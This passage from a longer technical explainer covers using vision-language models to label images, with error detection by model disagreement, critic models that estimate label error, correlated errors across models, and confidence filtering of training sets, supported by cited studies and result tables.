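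A model that has learned the wrong boundary between two classes will usually repeat its mistake when asked again. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) measured this with current models that had to click on the right point in an image. A second call to the same model repeated 64% to 83% of the errors. When disagreement between two calls was used to flag errors, a second call to GPT-6.1 caught 4 of its 23 errors, while a call to a different model caught 14.

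### Disagreement between two models

*Human-Corrected Labels Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) selects images for review based on disagreement between two models alone. CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each label every image. Matching labels are accepted, and a person labels the other images. The table gives the results in percent. The fourth column can be calculated from the others, and the last assumes every human label is correct.

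| Dataset | CLIP right | Qwen right | Images sent to people | CLIP's errors among them | Agreed labels right | Final labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 75.7 | 45.8 | 56.0 | 87 | 93.0 | 96.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (small photos) | 73.0 | 38.7 | 64.1 | 93 | 94.6 | 98.1 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 87.6 | 65.4 | 35.6 | 92 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 89.8 | 48.9 | 50.7 | 83 | 96.5 | 98.3 |
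| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 43.2 | 39.4 | 73.6 | 92 | 81.8 | 95.2 |
| DTD (textures) | 52.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 81 | 81.3 | 91.0 |

Reviewing the images on which CLIP and Qwen disagree catches most of CLIP's errors, but people have to label between a third and three quarters of the images. Much of that work is unnecessary. On Food-101, 83% of the images sent to people were ones that CLIP had labeled correctly and Qwen had not. Qwen's low accuracy may partly come from the prompt, which asked for the class number instead of the class name. With a more accurate second model, people would have fewer images to label.

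Disagreement is also all or nothing, so it can't be used to rank images for review. If the models disagree on 5,000 images and people can review only 2,000, they need another way to choose which ones, and the token score is an obvious choice. Li and colleagues don't compare disagreement with a confidence ranking at the same number of reviews. That comparison would have shown whether the second model is worth running.

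Accepting any label on which two of three models agree leaves fewer images for people to review, but it can make a classifier trained on the labels less accurate. When Li and colleagues added LLaVA, the share of CIFAR-100 images sent to people fell from 56% to 33%, and the trained classifier was as accurate as before. On Caltech-101, however, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 74.2%, presumably because the two weaker models often agreed on a wrong label and outvoted CLIP.

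This method can catch a confidently wrong label when only one model makes the mistake. For instance, CLIP labels a picture of a gramophone "crocodile head", and a model with different training is unlikely to do the same. The method misses mistakes that both models make. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found pictures for which three separately trained VLMs confidently gave the same wrong answer while ignoring the image.

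Such shared mistakes are common enough to affect the choice of a second model. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) estimates that 17 VLMs from eight families provide only as much variety as 2.5 to 3.6 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when Llama 3.2's 90-billion-parameter vision model and the text model it resembles were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company tend to agree on errors more often, so the second model should come from a different company. More accurate models also share more of their errors, so disagreement may become less informative as models improve.

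### A second model that looks for errors

Annotation with Critical Thinking (ACT) uses a second model as a critic. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o reason about each item before labeling it. The critic then received the image, the list of classes and the chosen label, reasoned about them, and output a probability that the label was wrong. People reviewed the labels with the highest error probabilities until the budget ran out.

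The review budget in the main tests equalled GPT-4o's error rate, so a perfect critic would have found every error. The table shows the share of errors actually found, calculated from the number of correct labels that people reviewed needlessly. Random review would find about the share of errors given in the second column.

| Dataset | Labels reviewed | Errors found, GPT-4o as its own critic | Errors found, best other critic |
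|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 11.5% | 51% | 53% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 21.8% | 51% | 53% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 9.6% | 24% | 34% |
| VQA-RAD (yes-or-no radiology questions) | 30.2% | 57% | 60% |

Under the earlier assumption of normality, a score would need an AUROC of about 0.86 to match GPT-4o's self-criticism on CIFAR-10, but only 0.69 on Stanford Cars. The critic was weakest where the classes were most alike, and using a different model as the critic helped most there. For a new task, the researchers recommend testing several models on a small labelled set, then using the most accurate as the labeller and the second most accurate as the critic. They also recommend reviewing a share of the labels somewhat larger than the error rate. Reviewing an extra 10% nearly closed the remaining gap to human labels in later training on four of the six datasets (two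 of the six contain short texts).

Reading the critic's confidence from the probability of "yes" or "no" sometimes worked better than asking it for a number, but it beat the best of the written estimates on only two of the six datasets. The best critics were closed models whose probabilities the researchers didn't use.

The cost depends mostly on how the critic runs. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the researchers estimate $4,000 for human labels alone and $600 for GPT-4o acting as its own critic, including $400 for human review. The total rises to $2,500 when the critic is Qwen2.5-VL on rented hardware. These are 2025 estimates, but they show that a second model can cost more than the human review it guides.

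A critic compares the label with the image and doesn't use the first model's token probabilities, so it checks a label with a probability of 0.98 like any other. It can catch a confident error that the image clearly contradicts, such as a habitual answer. It can also apply a project's definitions if the prompt states them, for example that hermit crabs count as "other". It is unlikely to catch a lobster labelled "crab" if it has learned the same wrong boundary between the two as the first model, which is necessarily the case when a model criticises its own labels.

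### Filtering a training set

When labels will be used to train another model, deleting the low-scored ones without review can discard many correct labels. In the example with an AUROC of 0.80, deleting the lowest 2,000 removes 815 wrong labels and 1,185 right ones. The right ones are mostly on harder images, such as those with unusual views, poor light or classes that resemble each other. Rare classes can nearly disappear. If the data contain 60 correctly labelled lobsters and the model was uncertain between "lobster" and "crab" on 50 of them, a strict cut-off leaves only ten. Deletion also leaves in every wrong label that the model gave with high confidence.

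Discarding low-confidence labels can still improve a classifier, even though it leaves fewer training images. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) tested this on medical images labelled by BiomedCLIP, a contrastive model. Keeping only the more confident half of the labels raised their accuracy from 72.8% to 83.6%. When the training set also contained 50 or more expert labels, this filtering improved the trained classifier's AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03. With 20 or fewer expert labels, it made the classifier slightly worse, because the number of images mattered more than the quality of their labels.

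Other tests found little benefit. *CARPRT* (2026) reports small and inconsistent gains from filtering by confidence or entropy. In *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026), a model trained partly on its own labels did no better when the least confident ones were left out. The paper's explanation is that filtering keeps labels that fit the model's existing predictions and removes those that could have taught it something new. Each setting was run only once, so a small effect in either direction is possible.

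Choosing the most confident labels within each class keeps rare classes in the data. *Handling Imbalanced Pseudolabels for Vision-Language Models* (2025) selects up to the same number of labels from each predicted class. *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) sets that number to the average size of the smallest predicted classes. But both methods are biased toward easy images within a class, and neither can restore a class that the model never predicts.

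Reviewing doubtful labels keeps the hard images in the training data and corrects their labels. With ACT, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 88.7% for human labels and 81.6% for GPT-4o's unreviewed labels. Part of the gain came from giving unreviewed labels less weight in training, since the same labels with equal weights gave 85.6%. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, the gap between ACT and human labels was 2.0 points.

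If there are too many doubtful labels to review, a random sample of them is worth labelling by hand and keeping, so that the training set contains at least some hard cases. The test images should not be filtered, because filtering would remove the same kinds of hard images as it does from the training set and make the model look more accurate than it will be in use.
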